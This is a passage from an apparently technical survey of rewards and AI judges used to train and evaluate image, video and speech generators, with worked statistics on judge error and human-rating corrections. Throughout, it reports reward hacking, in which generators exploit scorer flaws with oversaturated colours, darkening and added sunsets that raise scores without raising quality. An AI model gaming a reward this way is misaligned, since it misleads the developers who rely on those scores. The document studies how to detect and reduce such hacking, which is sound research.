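Choosing the weights for combined rewards takes trial and error. In *FlowSE-GRPO* (2026), training on DNSMOS alone pushed its score to an implausible 3.59. Adding rewards for content and speaker similarity reduced the problem, but only when DNSMOS had a suitable weight. DNSMOS dominated the training if its weight was too high and barely improved if it was too low. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) found a similar conflict in a speech generator. Raising the DNSMOS weight from 0.2 to 1.0 slowed the improvement in similarity to the target speaker, and the final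 system used 0.4.

Combining rewards can't correct a fault that none of them penalises. When Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro on HPS and the object detector together, the scores improved more steadily, but the images still had oversaturated colours and distorted objects.

Averages can also hide how rarely several rewards improve together on the same image. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on four scorers, separately and together. Training on HPS alone raised the HPS score of 88% of images but the CLIP score of only 37%, and all four scores rose for just 8%.

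Ba and colleagues argue that one cause of reward hacking is using the same target score for every prompt. A prompt for a dramatic landscape may allow higher scores than one for a plain cardboard box. If training pushes both towards the same target, the generator may be able to raise the box's score only by exploiting the scorer's mistakes.

Their method gives each prompt its own targets. The generator makes 50 images for the prompt, and the method keeps those on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other image scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. Training then moves new images towards the scores on that frontier. During training, GPT-4o checks for early signs of collapse so that the method can drop the reward responsible and return to an earlier version of the generator. GPT-4o's decisions matched those of human experts in 90.5% of 200 such cases.

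Unlike most studies of image rewards, this one had people compare the trained generators. Ten annotators compared images made from 300 prompts, judging how well each image followed its prompt and how attractive it looked.

| Alternative | Comparisons won by the Pareto method |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of all four rewards | 80% |
| Original generator, without this training | 76% |
| HPS alone | 74% |
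| HP alone | 61% |

HP, a newer scorer, predicted human choices with 88% accuracy in Ba and colleagues' tests, compared with 73% for HPS. The Pareto method's narrowest win was over training on HP alone. It beat the weighted sum by about as much as it beat the original generator, which suggests that training on the sum produced little visible improvement. This is indirect evidence that one good reward can be better than a mixture that includes weak ones, because the annotators did not compare these alternatives with each other.

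### Staying close to the original generator

Another defence is to subtract a penalty when the generator moves away from its original behaviour:

objective = average reward − β × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the trained generator's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The generator that maximises this objective gives each output a probability proportional to

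original probability × e^(reward / β)

Suppose the judge overrates one image in 10,000 by two points and gives all other images the same score. The table shows how common the overrated images become if training reaches this optimum:

| β | Increase in relative probability | Share of images that are overrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 times | 0.07% |
| 0.5 | 55 times | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 22,000 times | 69% |

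Overrated images will dominate the generator's output unless the penalty is strong enough to keep them rare. But the same formula applies to images that deserve their higher scores, so a penalty that suppresses images overrated by two points also suppresses images that are two points better.

Alavi and Williamson left this penalty out, so only the reward model limited hacking. Their enhancer may therefore have drifted further than it would have with the penalty. They did not repeat the experiment with the penalty, so the size of the difference is unknown.

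Stopping training early is a cruder way to limit drift. It works only if someone notices the decline in quality, which the reward does not show, and it does not remove the cause.

A more selective approach applies the reward during only part of the generation process. Many image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, argue that the early steps are too noisy for the final score to be a useful guide, and that optimising the last steps raises the score mostly by exaggerating details. They apply the preference reward only in the middle steps and use the last steps to keep the image stable. At the same aesthetic score, their method did better than competing methods on automated measures of fidelity, diversity and richness.

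### Pairwise rewards

The training procedure can magnify a judge's small errors. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the generator makes a group of images from one prompt, and each image's advantage determines how strongly training favours or discourages it:

advantage = (image's score − group average) / group standard deviation

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, point out that dividing by the standard deviation inflates tiny differences. Take two groups of four images:

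| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores that barely differ | 0.280 | 0.281 | 0.282 | 0.283 |
| Advantages | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Scores that differ widely | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| Advantages | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

The gaps in the second group are a hundred times larger than those in the first, but the advantages are the same. A difference of 0.001 in the first group may reflect only a slight bias towards brighter colours, yet it affects training as strongly as a large difference in quality.

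When Wang and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2 as the reward, the score kept rising while image quality collapsed at around step 160, with severe oversaturation. With UnifiedReward as the reward, the images gradually became unnaturally dark.

Their alternative, Pref-GRPO, has a judge compare every pair of images in the group. Each image's reward is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins. Wang and colleagues argue that win rates are spread more widely than raw scores, which keeps small gaps from being exaggerated.

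The arithmetic supports only part of this explanation. If the judge ranks four images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which again gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so four nearly identical images still get very different advantages.

Win rates limit the effect of one unusually high score. With scores of 0.279, 0.280, 0.281 and 0.290, the top image's advantage is 1.71 when calculated from the raw scores but 1.34 from the win rates. A pairwise judge may also rank the images more accurately because it sees them together, as most judges did in the *GenArena* tests.

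Wang and colleagues tried to separate these effects by keeping UnifiedReward as the judge but converting its scores into win rates. The table shows results on UniGenBench, where Gemini-2.5-Pro checks whether images meet the requirements in their prompts, and scores from two learned scorers not used in training.

| Training reward for FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
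| None | 61.3 | 22.42 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 22.62 | 1.34 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.8 | 22.61 | 1.30 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 22.88 | 1.38 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 22.91 | 1.39 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.5 | 23.02 | 1.44 |

Converting the scores into win rates added only 0.7 points on UniGenBench, compared with 5.8 for Pref-GRPO's pairwise judge. Wang and colleagues also report that the conversion greatly reduced the drift towards dark images, and they conclude from example images that relative comparison is the main source of stability. The UniGenBench results suggest that most of the improvement in following prompts came from the better judge.

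The HPSv2 row shows that hacking can be hard to detect with similar scorers. Training on HPSv2 tended to produce oversaturated images that followed prompts less well, but PickScore and ImageReward both rose. Both scorers learned from the same kind of data as HPSv2, so they may share some of its weaknesses. Adding CLIP to the reward brought the UniGenBench score back to about its original level and reduced the oversaturation without removing it.

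Pairwise rewards require more computation. A group of eight images has 28 pairs, and in Wang and colleagues' tests the time spent on judging rose from 3 to 7 seconds per training step. With 16 images per group, it rose from 5 to 22 seconds.

People checked 400 of Gemini's verdicts in this study and agreed with 83% of them. They did not compare images from the trained generators, so it is unclear how much better Pref-GRPO's images would look to a person. The study also doesn't show how much of the stability came from the KL penalty in its training objective, because it did not test the penalty separately.

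Wang and colleagues tested how well Pref-GRPO tolerates mistakes by reversing 10% of the pairwise verdicts at random, which lowered its UniGenBench score only from 69.5 to 67.9. This is a mild test because the errors were random. A judge that always prefers the darker of two similar images would push the generator in the same direction at every step.

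## Reward models trained on judges' labels

Training a generator can require tens of thousands of scores, and a large judge is often too slow to supply them. Developers therefore have the judge label a collection of outputs once, train a smaller reward model on those labels, and use the smaller model to train the generator.

In *ROBOALIGN-R1*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on a judge's labels for a video generator that predicts what a robot's camera will see as the robot follows an instruction, such as moving an apple near a bowl. The judge is a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and takes about 2.8 seconds to score a video. The reward model has 98 million parameters and takes about 20 milliseconds. At those speeds, scoring 40,000 videos on one graphics card would take the judge about 31 hours and the reward model about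 13 minutes.

Errors can enter at every step. The judge may mislabel outputs, the reward model may copy the labels imperfectly, and training may move the generator towards outputs unlike any that the judge labelled. To limit the last problem, Wu and colleagues had the judge label new videos from the generator during training and updated the reward model with them. This raised the generator's final score from 8.09 to 8.52 out of 10. Updating keeps the reward model close to the judge, but it can't correct the judge's mistakes. The same judge gave the final scores, so its mistakes may affect those too.

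### Random and systematic errors

Suppose people prefer image A to image B 80% of the time. With enough of their choices, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss would score A higher than B by ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. Now suppose a judge supplies the labels and flips 30% of them at random. A then wins

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%

of the labels, and the learned gap shrinks to ln(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49. A still scores higher, and more data makes that result more reliable. With 25 labels, B would win the majority by chance about 11% of the time, but with 101 labels it would do so less than 1% of the time. The smaller gap also matters little in GRPO, which rescales the scores within each group.

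A consistent preference has a different effect. Suppose the judge flips nothing at random but adds 2 points to any image with sunset light, and only B has it:

| Error in the labels | Labels favouring A | Learned gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.39 |
| 30% flipped at random | 62% | 0.49 |
| 2-point bonus for sunset light | 35% | −0.61 |

The reward model now learns that B is better. More labels only bring its estimate closer to −0.61.

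A judge's overall accuracy doesn't show which kind of error it makes. Suppose a judge picks the sunset image whenever exactly one of the two images has sunset light, and is right about every other pair. If 10% of pairs have exactly one sunset image, and that image is better in half of them, the judge is right 95% of the time. The judge with random flips is right only 70% of the time, but it would be safer to train on, because training on the 95% judge's labels would teach the generator to add sunsets.

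Developers can turn some systematic errors into random ones. *MJ-BENCH* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) found that the judge InternVL-Chat picked the better image 75.8% of the time when that image came first and 34.8% of the time when it came second. If developers shuffle the order, position no longer favours any kind of image. But the judge's average accuracy would still be only 55%, so they would need roughly 90 times as many labels as with a perfect judge.

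### A critic's unrequested habits

Li and colleagues tested both kinds of error in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*. They used a vision-language model as a critic instead of using a reward model. The critic lists the faults in an image and rewrites the prompt to correct them. They then trained the generator to respond to the original prompt more as it would to the rewritten one.

The rewrites often add details that were not in the original prompt. When an image for "four brown monkeys" showed only three, the critic's rewrite specified four but also put them on a mossy log in golden sunset light. Between 59% and 74% of the ordinary critic's rewrites added a background or lighting, depending on the generator.

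To measure how far such habits spread, the researchers told the critic to describe every scene as lit by a warm sunset. They then compared three ways of learning from it:

- **Full rewrite:** the generator learns from the rewritten prompt as it stands.
- **Contrast with the user's wording:** it learns the difference between the rewrite and a short description of the faulty image, such as "three brown monkeys".
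- **Matched pair:** it learns the difference between two versions of the rewrite that are identical except for the fault, such as four monkeys on a log at sunset and three monkeys on a log at sunset.

The table shows the percentage of images with sunset light on test prompts.

| Generator | Before training | Full rewrite | Contrast with the user's wording | Matched pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 1.4 | 87.1 | 98.6 | 1.2 |
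| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium | 2.2 | 82.1 | 99.6 | 2.4 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 2.7 | 85.0 | 89.9 | 2.1 |

The matched pair works because both versions mention the sunset, so that detail cancels out. In the other contrast, only the rewrite mentions the sunset, so the generator learns to mention it along with making the correction.

Ordinary checks could easily have missed the habit. The sunset critic's pass-or-fail verdicts matched the ordinary critic's about 99% of the time on the same 800 images from Qwen-Image-2512. GenEval 2, a benchmark, doesn't penalise unrequested lighting, so when Qwen-Image-2512 learned by contrast with the user's wording, its score rose from 31.8 to 37.6 even though nearly every image acquired a sunset.

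Random errors did much less damage. Li and colleagues replaced some of the critic's comments with comments about other failed prompts. Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium scored 19.6 on GenEval 2 before training. After training with the matched-pair method, it scored 30.9 with correct comments, 30.4 with a quarter of them replaced and 28.4 with half replaced. Even with half replaced, it kept more than three-quarters of its improvement, and no new recurring feature appeared in its images.

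The sunset instruction was deliberately extreme. The ordinary critic had a milder effect, reducing the share of Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium's images with plain backgrounds from 62% to about 49% under the two methods that don't cancel the added scenery. A rewritten prompt also conveys style more directly than a single score does. The experiment therefore shows that a critic's habits can pass to a generator, but it doesn't measure how strongly they would pass through a reward model.

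### Labels built from checklists

*FIRM-Video* tries to make the labels themselves more accurate by having models check specific items before any score is given. To rate how well a video follows its prompt, a language model splits the prompt into yes-or-no questions and gives each an importance from 1 to 5. A commercial multimodal model answers the questions from the video's frames, and a formula calculates the score:

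score = importance of the requirements met / importance of all requirements

For the prompt "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep", the importances might be 5 for the pigs, 5 for the sheep, 4 for the jump, 4 for the number and 2 for the colour. A video with only two pigs would then score 16/20, or 0.80, which fixed cut-offs convert to a rating of 3 out of 5. A video with three brown pigs would score 0.90 and get a 4.

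Physical plausibility needs a different list, because an error may involve something that isn't in the prompt. A vision-language model first lists the objects and actions in the video without seeing the prompt. A language model turns this list into questions about possible faults, and the commercial model answers them. For visual quality, the commercial model checks the video against a standard list of defects and gives the rating itself.

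For the first two criteria, a formula sets the score before a language model writes the explanation, so the explanation can't influence the score. The reward model, based on Qwen3-VL-8B, learned from 88,044 explanations and ratings of 29,348 videos. It rates a video in one pass, without a checklist.

Human experts rated 250 other videos on the same three criteria. The table gives each model's average error in points and its Spearman correlation with the experts. The first row shows what a judge would get by answering 3 every time, calculated from the published distribution of expert ratings.

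| Judge | Average error | Follows the prompt | Physical plausibility | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 3 | 1.03 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 1.33 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| The labelling procedure itself | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 | 1.08 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 1.16 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.41 |

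The trained model has a much smaller average error than GPT-5 or Gemini-3.1-Pro, partly because of how it uses the scale. Both commercial models have larger errors than a judge that always answers 3, although their rankings of the videos are clearly informative. Correlations matter more for a reward, and the trained model's are about the same as theirs, which is still a good result for a small model that works in one pass.

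The trained model also performs almost as well as the procedure that labelled its data, so most of its remaining error probably comes from the labels. The gap between them is largest on physical plausibility and visual quality, where the model's correlation is 0.10 lower.

*FIRM-Video* doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the checklists. Measuring that would require training the same model on ordinary overall ratings from the same commercial judge. The paper used the reward model only to choose among finished videos, so it also doesn't show how reliable the scores would remain if a generator were trained to maximise them.

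### Testing against the judge that supplied the labels

A reward model can look excellent if its developers test it against the judge that labelled its data. Suppose the judge makes the same pairwise choice as people 80% of the time, and the reward model makes the same choice as the judge 95% of the time. If the copying errors are independent of the judge's errors, the reward model agrees with people on

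0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 77%

of pairs. The developers would see 95%. Copying the judge perfectly would raise that figure to 100%, but agreement with people would reach only 80%.

Testing the trained generator with the same judge that labelled the reward model's training data hides the judge's errors. If the judge scores images with sunset light too highly, the reward model learns that bias, the generator learns to add sunset light, and the judge again scores those images too highly in the final test.

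The main result in *ROBOALIGN-R1* has this weakness. The trained generator scored 8.52, 10.1% above its closest rival, but the scores came from the judge whose labels had trained the reward model. Wu and colleagues also asked people to compare the generator's videos with those of three rivals, without telling them which was which:

| Rival | Judge's score for the rival | Trained generator preferred | Tie |
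|---|---|---|---|
| iVideoGPT | 7.74 | 66.7% | 10.0% |
| RLVR-World | 6.54 | 59.3% | 14.0% |
| Wan2.2 with extra training | 6.01 | 62.0% | 12.7% |

People preferred the trained generator to all three rivals, which supports the claim that it improved on them. The judge scored iVideoGPT as the closest rival, but people preferred the trained generator over iVideoGPT by the widest margin. The percentages are consistent with about 150 votes per comparison, so the differences between rivals could be due to chance. Still, the mismatch suggests that the judge's scores are a poor guide to the size of the improvement.

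Wu and colleagues tested the judge and eight other models on 50 videos that people had rated. The judge's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.89 with the human ratings, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4.1, the best of the other models, and 0.58 for the judge's base model before training.

With 50 videos, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is roughly 0.81 to 0.94 for the judge and 0.60 to 0.85 for GPT-4.1. The judge's lead is probably real, but 50 videos are too few to rank the four commercial models, whose correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.75. The judge's correlation stayed between 0.86 and 0.91 over five repeats of the test, all on the same 50 videos, so the repeats show how much its answers vary but not how well it would do on other videos.

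A test this small can also easily miss rare but serious mistakes. Half of the sample was real recordings that the researchers had deliberately damaged, for example by shuffling frames, and the judge had trained on similar recordings. The rest came from other video generators. The test therefore shows little about how the judge rates videos from a generator trained to get high ratings from it, and it didn't include the small reward model that supplied the training scores.

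### Human labels and judge labels

To measure what is lost by replacing human labelers with a judge, researchers could have both label the same outputs, train a reward model on each set of labels, train a generator with each reward model, and have people compare the generators' outputs. None of *FIRM-Video*, *ROBOALIGN-R1* and *MJ-BENCH* makes this comparison, although two of them come close.

*FIRM-Video* trained a scorer on model-made labels, taking about 27,000 of its videos from the dataset used to train VideoScore2, which was rated mostly by people. It then used each scorer to choose the best of eight videos from each of three generators. Its own scorer's choices did slightly better on VBench, an automated benchmark, with total scores of 80.7, 79.7 and 82.4 against 80.0, 78.7 and 81.6 for VideoScore2. This is encouraging for judges' labels, but the two scorers also differ in other ways,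 and no people compared the chosen videos.

In *MJ-BENCH*, Chen and colleagues trained six copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each on a different judge's choices between images. They used DPO, which trains the generator on preferred and rejected images without a separate reward model. Five of the judges were general-purpose vision-language models, and the sixth was HPSv2.1, a scorer trained on human choices. People then ranked the six generators' images for 100 prompts on each criterion. The table gives the average ranks, where lower is better.

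| Judge that supplied the choices | Match with the prompt | Safety | Lack of social bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 2.35 | 2.39 | 2.21 |
| GPT-4o | 2.50 | 1.89 | 2.10 |
| Gemini Ultra | 2.54 | 1.64 | 2.44 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.62 | 2.10 | 2.86 |
| GPT-4 Vision | 2.68 | 1.94 | 2.57 |
| InternVL-Chat | 3.05 | 2.35 | 2.70 |

HPSv2.1 produced the generator that was best at matching prompts and worst on safety. Its training data recorded which images people preferred, not which they considered safe, so the human labels were little help with safety. The differences between generators may be small. Six generators ranked without ties would have an average rank of 3.5, and the averages here are all lower, so people must have tied many of the images.

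A judge's accuracy on test pairs also did not reliably predict how good the generator trained with it would be. InternVL-Chat was the third most accurate of the six judges at assessing how well images matched prompts, at 67.6% with ties excluded, yet people ranked its generator last. The judges and the generator are now obsolete, so the ranking no longer matters much.

Many reward models now learn from both kinds of label. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) combined 248,000 pairs from existing preference datasets with 69,000 pairs for which GPT-4o wrote a criterion and chose the output that met it better. Three other models checked GPT-4o's labels, but this can't remove mistakes that all four share.

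The resulting reward model was tested on 3,725 pairs labelled by people and chose correctly 73.7% of the time, excluding ties. Because the test labels came from people, errors the model shared with GPT-4o would lower this figure rather than raise it.

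## Correcting a judge with a small set of human ratings

An evaluator can correct a judge's average score for a generator by having people rate a small sample of the outputs. The evaluator can use these ratings to estimate the judge's average error, but not to tell which of its other scores are wrong. The correction therefore helps to measure a generator, but not to pick the best of several images or to reward single outputs in training.

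### Working back from the error rates

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can solve the formula for its observed pass rate to find the true rate. With q₁ again the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of faulty ones that it rejects,

true rate = (observed rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

The evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Have people and the judge rate the same sample of outputs.
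2. Calculate q₁ from the outputs that people accepted and q₀ from those they rejected.
3. Run the judge on a much larger set and put its pass rate into the formula.

For the judge that was right 70% of the time on both sides and reported a 60% preference as 54%, the formula gives (0.54 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 60%.

Lee and colleagues recommend this correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They also show when the uncorrected score is too high or too low. If a judge accepts 90% of good outputs and rejects 70% of faulty ones, the uncorrected score is too high for any generator whose true pass rate is below 75% and too low for any generator above that. GenEval's growing gap on strong generators fits this pattern.

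The method's weakness is that it divides by q₁ + q₀ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and faulty outputs equally often. When this denominator is 0.40, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a 2.5-point error in the result. Errors in q₁ and q₀ are magnified in the same way.

Suppose the 54% comes from 1,000 pairs, and people have rated another 200 pairs to measure the judge's accuracy. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives the corrected 60% a standard error of about 9 points. Running the judge on 100,000 pairs would reduce that only to about 8, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human ratings. Those 200 ratings alone would give a standard error of 3.5 points.

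The corrected rate can even be impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether items recommended by language models exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, people had found only three items that did not exist, so the estimate of q₀ was based on three labels. Three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were below zero.

### Measuring the average error directly

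Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a correction that needs no division:

estimate = judge's average over the large set + average of (human rating − judge's rating) over the labelled sample

Survey statisticians already knew this calculation as the difference estimator. It works for scores as well as pass-or-fail verdicts. If a MOS predictor gives a voice an average score of 3.4, and listeners rate a sample of the voice's recordings 0.3 points higher on average than the predictor does, the corrected estimate is 3.7.

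Take a judge that passes 75% of 10,000 images. People and the judge also rate another 400 images from the same generator, chosen in the same way:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 292 | 68 | 360 |
| People fail | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 304 | 96 | 400 |

People pass 90% of the sample and the judge passes 76%, so the judge is too strict by 14 points. Adding those 14 points to 75% gives an estimate of 89%.

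The standard error has one part for each set of images:

standard error = √(variance of (human − judge) / labelled images + variance of judge / other images)

The human rating minus the judge's rating is 1 for the 17% of images that only people pass, −1 for the 3% that only the judge passes, and 0 for the rest. The variance of this difference is 0.20 − 0.14² = 0.18, so the standard error is √(0.18 / 400 + 0.19 / 10,000), or about 2.2 points.

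The average of the 400 human ratings alone has a standard error of √(0.09 / 400), or 1.5 points. The correction removed a bias of about 14 points, but the corrected estimate was no more precise than the human average. The evaluator would have done better to report that average and ignore the judge's 10,000 verdicts.

A more accurate judge lowers the standard error. If people pass and the judge fails 3% of the images, and the reverse happens for 2%, the standard error drops to about 1.2 points. Human ratings alone would need more than 600 images to reach the same standard error.

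### When a judge adds precision

A judge helps if the difference between its ratings and people's varies less than people's ratings do. The margin must also cover the small uncertainty in the judge's average over the large set. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the condition is roughly

share of disagreements − (difference in pass rates)² < p × (1 − p)

where p is the human pass rate. The right-hand side is 0.25 when people pass half the images but only 0.09 when they pass 90%. Suppose a judge disagrees with people on 20% of images, equally often in each direction. It adds precision for the weaker generator and reduces it for the stronger one. A judge therefore has to become more accurate as generators improve just to remain useful.

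High raw agreement isn't enough to meet the condition. With a judge that passes every image, the correction simply returns the human average.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on scientific data and found that the number of human labels it saved varied widely. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 labels with the correction and 449 without it. In a test on gene expression, the correction reduced the number only from 900 to 764. In every test, treating the model's predictions as real measurements gave a confidence interval that did not contain the true value.

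A later version, PPI++, limits the damage from a weak judge by giving it a weight, λ:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average over the large set − judge's average on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The evaluator chooses the λ that gives the smallest standard error, which is about a quarter in the example with 400 labels. The methods then compare as follows:

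| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 75% | 0.4 points |
| Human ratings alone | 90% | 1.5 points |
| Working back from the error rates | 88% | 4.0 points |
| Adding the average error (λ = 1) | 89% | 2.2 points |
| Adding the average error, best λ | 90% | 1.4 points |

Using the judge alone gives the smallest standard error, but its estimate is by far the furthest from the true value. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also finds that PPI++ is more precise than working back from the judge's error rates, especially when the judge is little better than chance.

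Real image judges often fall close to the line. *UniGenBench++* reports how often three judges wrongly accepted or rejected its 1,200 human-labelled cases, and these error rates are enough to calculate how much each judge would help. The figures in the table are based on an unlimited supply of judged images, with the ten generators pooled.

| Judge | Kappa with people | Change in standard error, λ = 1 | Change in standard error, best λ |
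|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.56 | −5% | −17% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.53 | −1% | −15% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.21 | +29% | −2% |

At the best λ, adding GPT-5.6's verdicts improves precision about as much as collecting 47% more human labels. This meaningfully reduces the human labeling needed but comes nowhere near replacing it. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's verdicts add almost no precision at the best λ and reduce it considerably at λ = 1.

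### A separate correction for each generator

Reusing one generator's correction for another saves human labels, but it can put the wrong generator ahead. Suppose a judge rejects more of generator B's good images than of A's, perhaps because B's style is unfamiliar:

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 80% | 85% |
| Good images the judge accepts | 90% | 80% |
| Faulty images the judge rejects | 70% | 70% |
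| Judge's pass rate | 78% | 72.5% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 80% | 70.8% |
| Corrected with its own error rates | 80% | 85% |

B is five points better than A, but its raw score is 5.5 points lower. Correcting both generators' scores with A's error rates widens this false gap to 9.2 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data on text. Judges decided whether two models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions were right. On mathematics questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B assessed both models about equally well, with q₁ + q₀ − 1 at 0.64 for one and 0.67 for the other. On biology, the figures were 0.18 and 0.53, and using the same judge error rates for both models there produced a confident verdict in favour of the worse one.

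In speech, a correction that fits one set of samples can be wrong for another. In the Japanese listening test by Takagi and colleagues, UTMOS scored a synthetic voice with correct pitch patterns 0.56 points lower than listeners did. Adding 0.56 to its score for speech with incorrect pitch patterns in most phrases would give 4.03, but listeners rated that speech 2.16.

Fiedler suggests measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each generator before sharing anything between generators. Sharing is unsafe if the two accuracies clearly differ, and it may be unsafe even if they don't, because a small sample can easily miss a difference. The check also requires much of the labelling that sharing was supposed to save.

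The correction stops being valid when either the generator or the judge changes, because the judge may then make different mistakes. This happens fastest when the generator is being trained against the judge.

The difference method also needs a labelled sample that represents the outputs the evaluator wants to measure. If the 400 images in the earlier example had included 200 faulty ones, to better measure the judge's mistakes, people would have passed 50% and the judge about 56%. The method would then have lowered the judge's 75% to about 69%, instead of raising it to 89%. Working back from the error rates would still give about 88%, because q₁ and q₀ don't depend on how many faulty images the sample contains. Lee and colleagues prefer that method for this reason, although it requires the judge's error rates to be the same in the labelled sample and the outputs being measured.

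Raters also shouldn't see the judge's verdicts, because seeing them tends to make raters agree with the judge, which hides its errors. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdicts. Labels that developers used to write or tune the judge's prompt are also unsuitable, because the judge will probably make fewer mistakes on those outputs than on new ones.

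Even a perfect correction keeps any preference that the raters share, such as one for attractive faces.

### How many outputs people need to rate

The number of human labels needed to rank generators depends on how close the generators are in quality. Wang and colleagues tested this for *UniGenBench++* by repeatedly drawing smaller samples from their 1,200 labelled cases and ranking the ten generators by the human labels in each sample. The table shows how well those rankings matched the ranking from all 1,200 cases.

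| Labelled cases | Average Spearman correlation | Middle 95% of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.13–0.91 |
| 200 | 0.73 | 0.39–0.94 |
| 400 | 0.83 | 0.62–0.97 |
| 600 | 0.90 | 0.74–0.99 |
| 800 | 0.93 | 0.81–0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.91–1.00 |

They suggest 600 to 800 cases as a practical budget. With five annotators per case, that means 3,000 to 4,000 individual judgments.

These correlations are somewhat inflated because each sample is part of the full set it is compared with. A sample of 800, for example, contains two-thirds of the 1,200 cases. A sample of 800 new cases would probably match the full ranking less closely.

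The budget also covers all ten generators, so each gets 60 to 80 cases. At a pass rate of 85%, that gives a standard error of four to five points per generator. Samples of this size are enough to rank generators whose pass rates run from 61% to 94%, but not to separate those with similar rates. Gemini-2.5-Pro's uncorrected ranking, based on all 1,200 cases, matched the human ranking at 0.96. For a broad ranking, a few hundred human labels may therefore be more useful for checking the judge than for replacing it.

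Close comparisons need many more human ratings. If two generators have true pass rates of 90% and 91%, people would need to rate about 7,000 images from each to make the difference twice its standard error. The more accurate judge from the earlier example, which disagreed with people on 5% of images, would cut this to about 4,000 from each, provided the evaluator also ran it on a very large number of other images.

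### Panels of judges

Averaging several judges may be a cheaper remedy because it needs no human ratings. *TRACE-Bench* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on images that combine elements from several reference pictures. People and four judges answered the same yes-or-no questions about 400 images from two generators. The correlations compare scores for each requirement, and agreement is the share of individual answers that matched people's.

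| Judge | Pearson | Spearman | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.608 | 0.613 | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.580 | 0.542 | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.569 | 0.558 | 88.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.554 | 0.537 | 85.4% |
| Average of all four | 0.662 | 0.604 | 88.6% |

The panel raised the Pearson correlation from 0.608 to 0.662, but its agreement was only 0.2 points above the best single judge's, and its Spearman correlation was slightly lower than Gemini-3-Pro's. This is a modest gain for running four judges instead of one, though the panel would help more if a user didn't know in advance which judge was best.

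A panel can dilute one member's self-preference, as the caption panel did, but it can't remove mistakes that all its members share. Suppose each of three judges is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time, and a large enough panel would almost always be right. If instead each judge is still right 70% of the time, but all three get the same 20% of images wrong and make independent mistakes on the rest, a majority vote is right 77% of the time, and adding more such judges can't raise that above 80%.

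*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measured shared error among judges of text. In one of its datasets, three people and five language models rated 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlations between individual raters.

| Criterion | Two judges | A judge and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
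| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with each other as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with people, similar to what Lyu and colleagues found for images. The gap was much smaller for task quality, which raters could check against explicit requirements.

Mukherjee and colleagues then averaged the judges' scores in panels of different sizes. For a fair comparison, they set aside one person's ratings and compared both those ratings and the panel's average with the average of the other two people. The correlations below are approximate conversions of their published results, and the column for an unlimited panel is their extrapolation.

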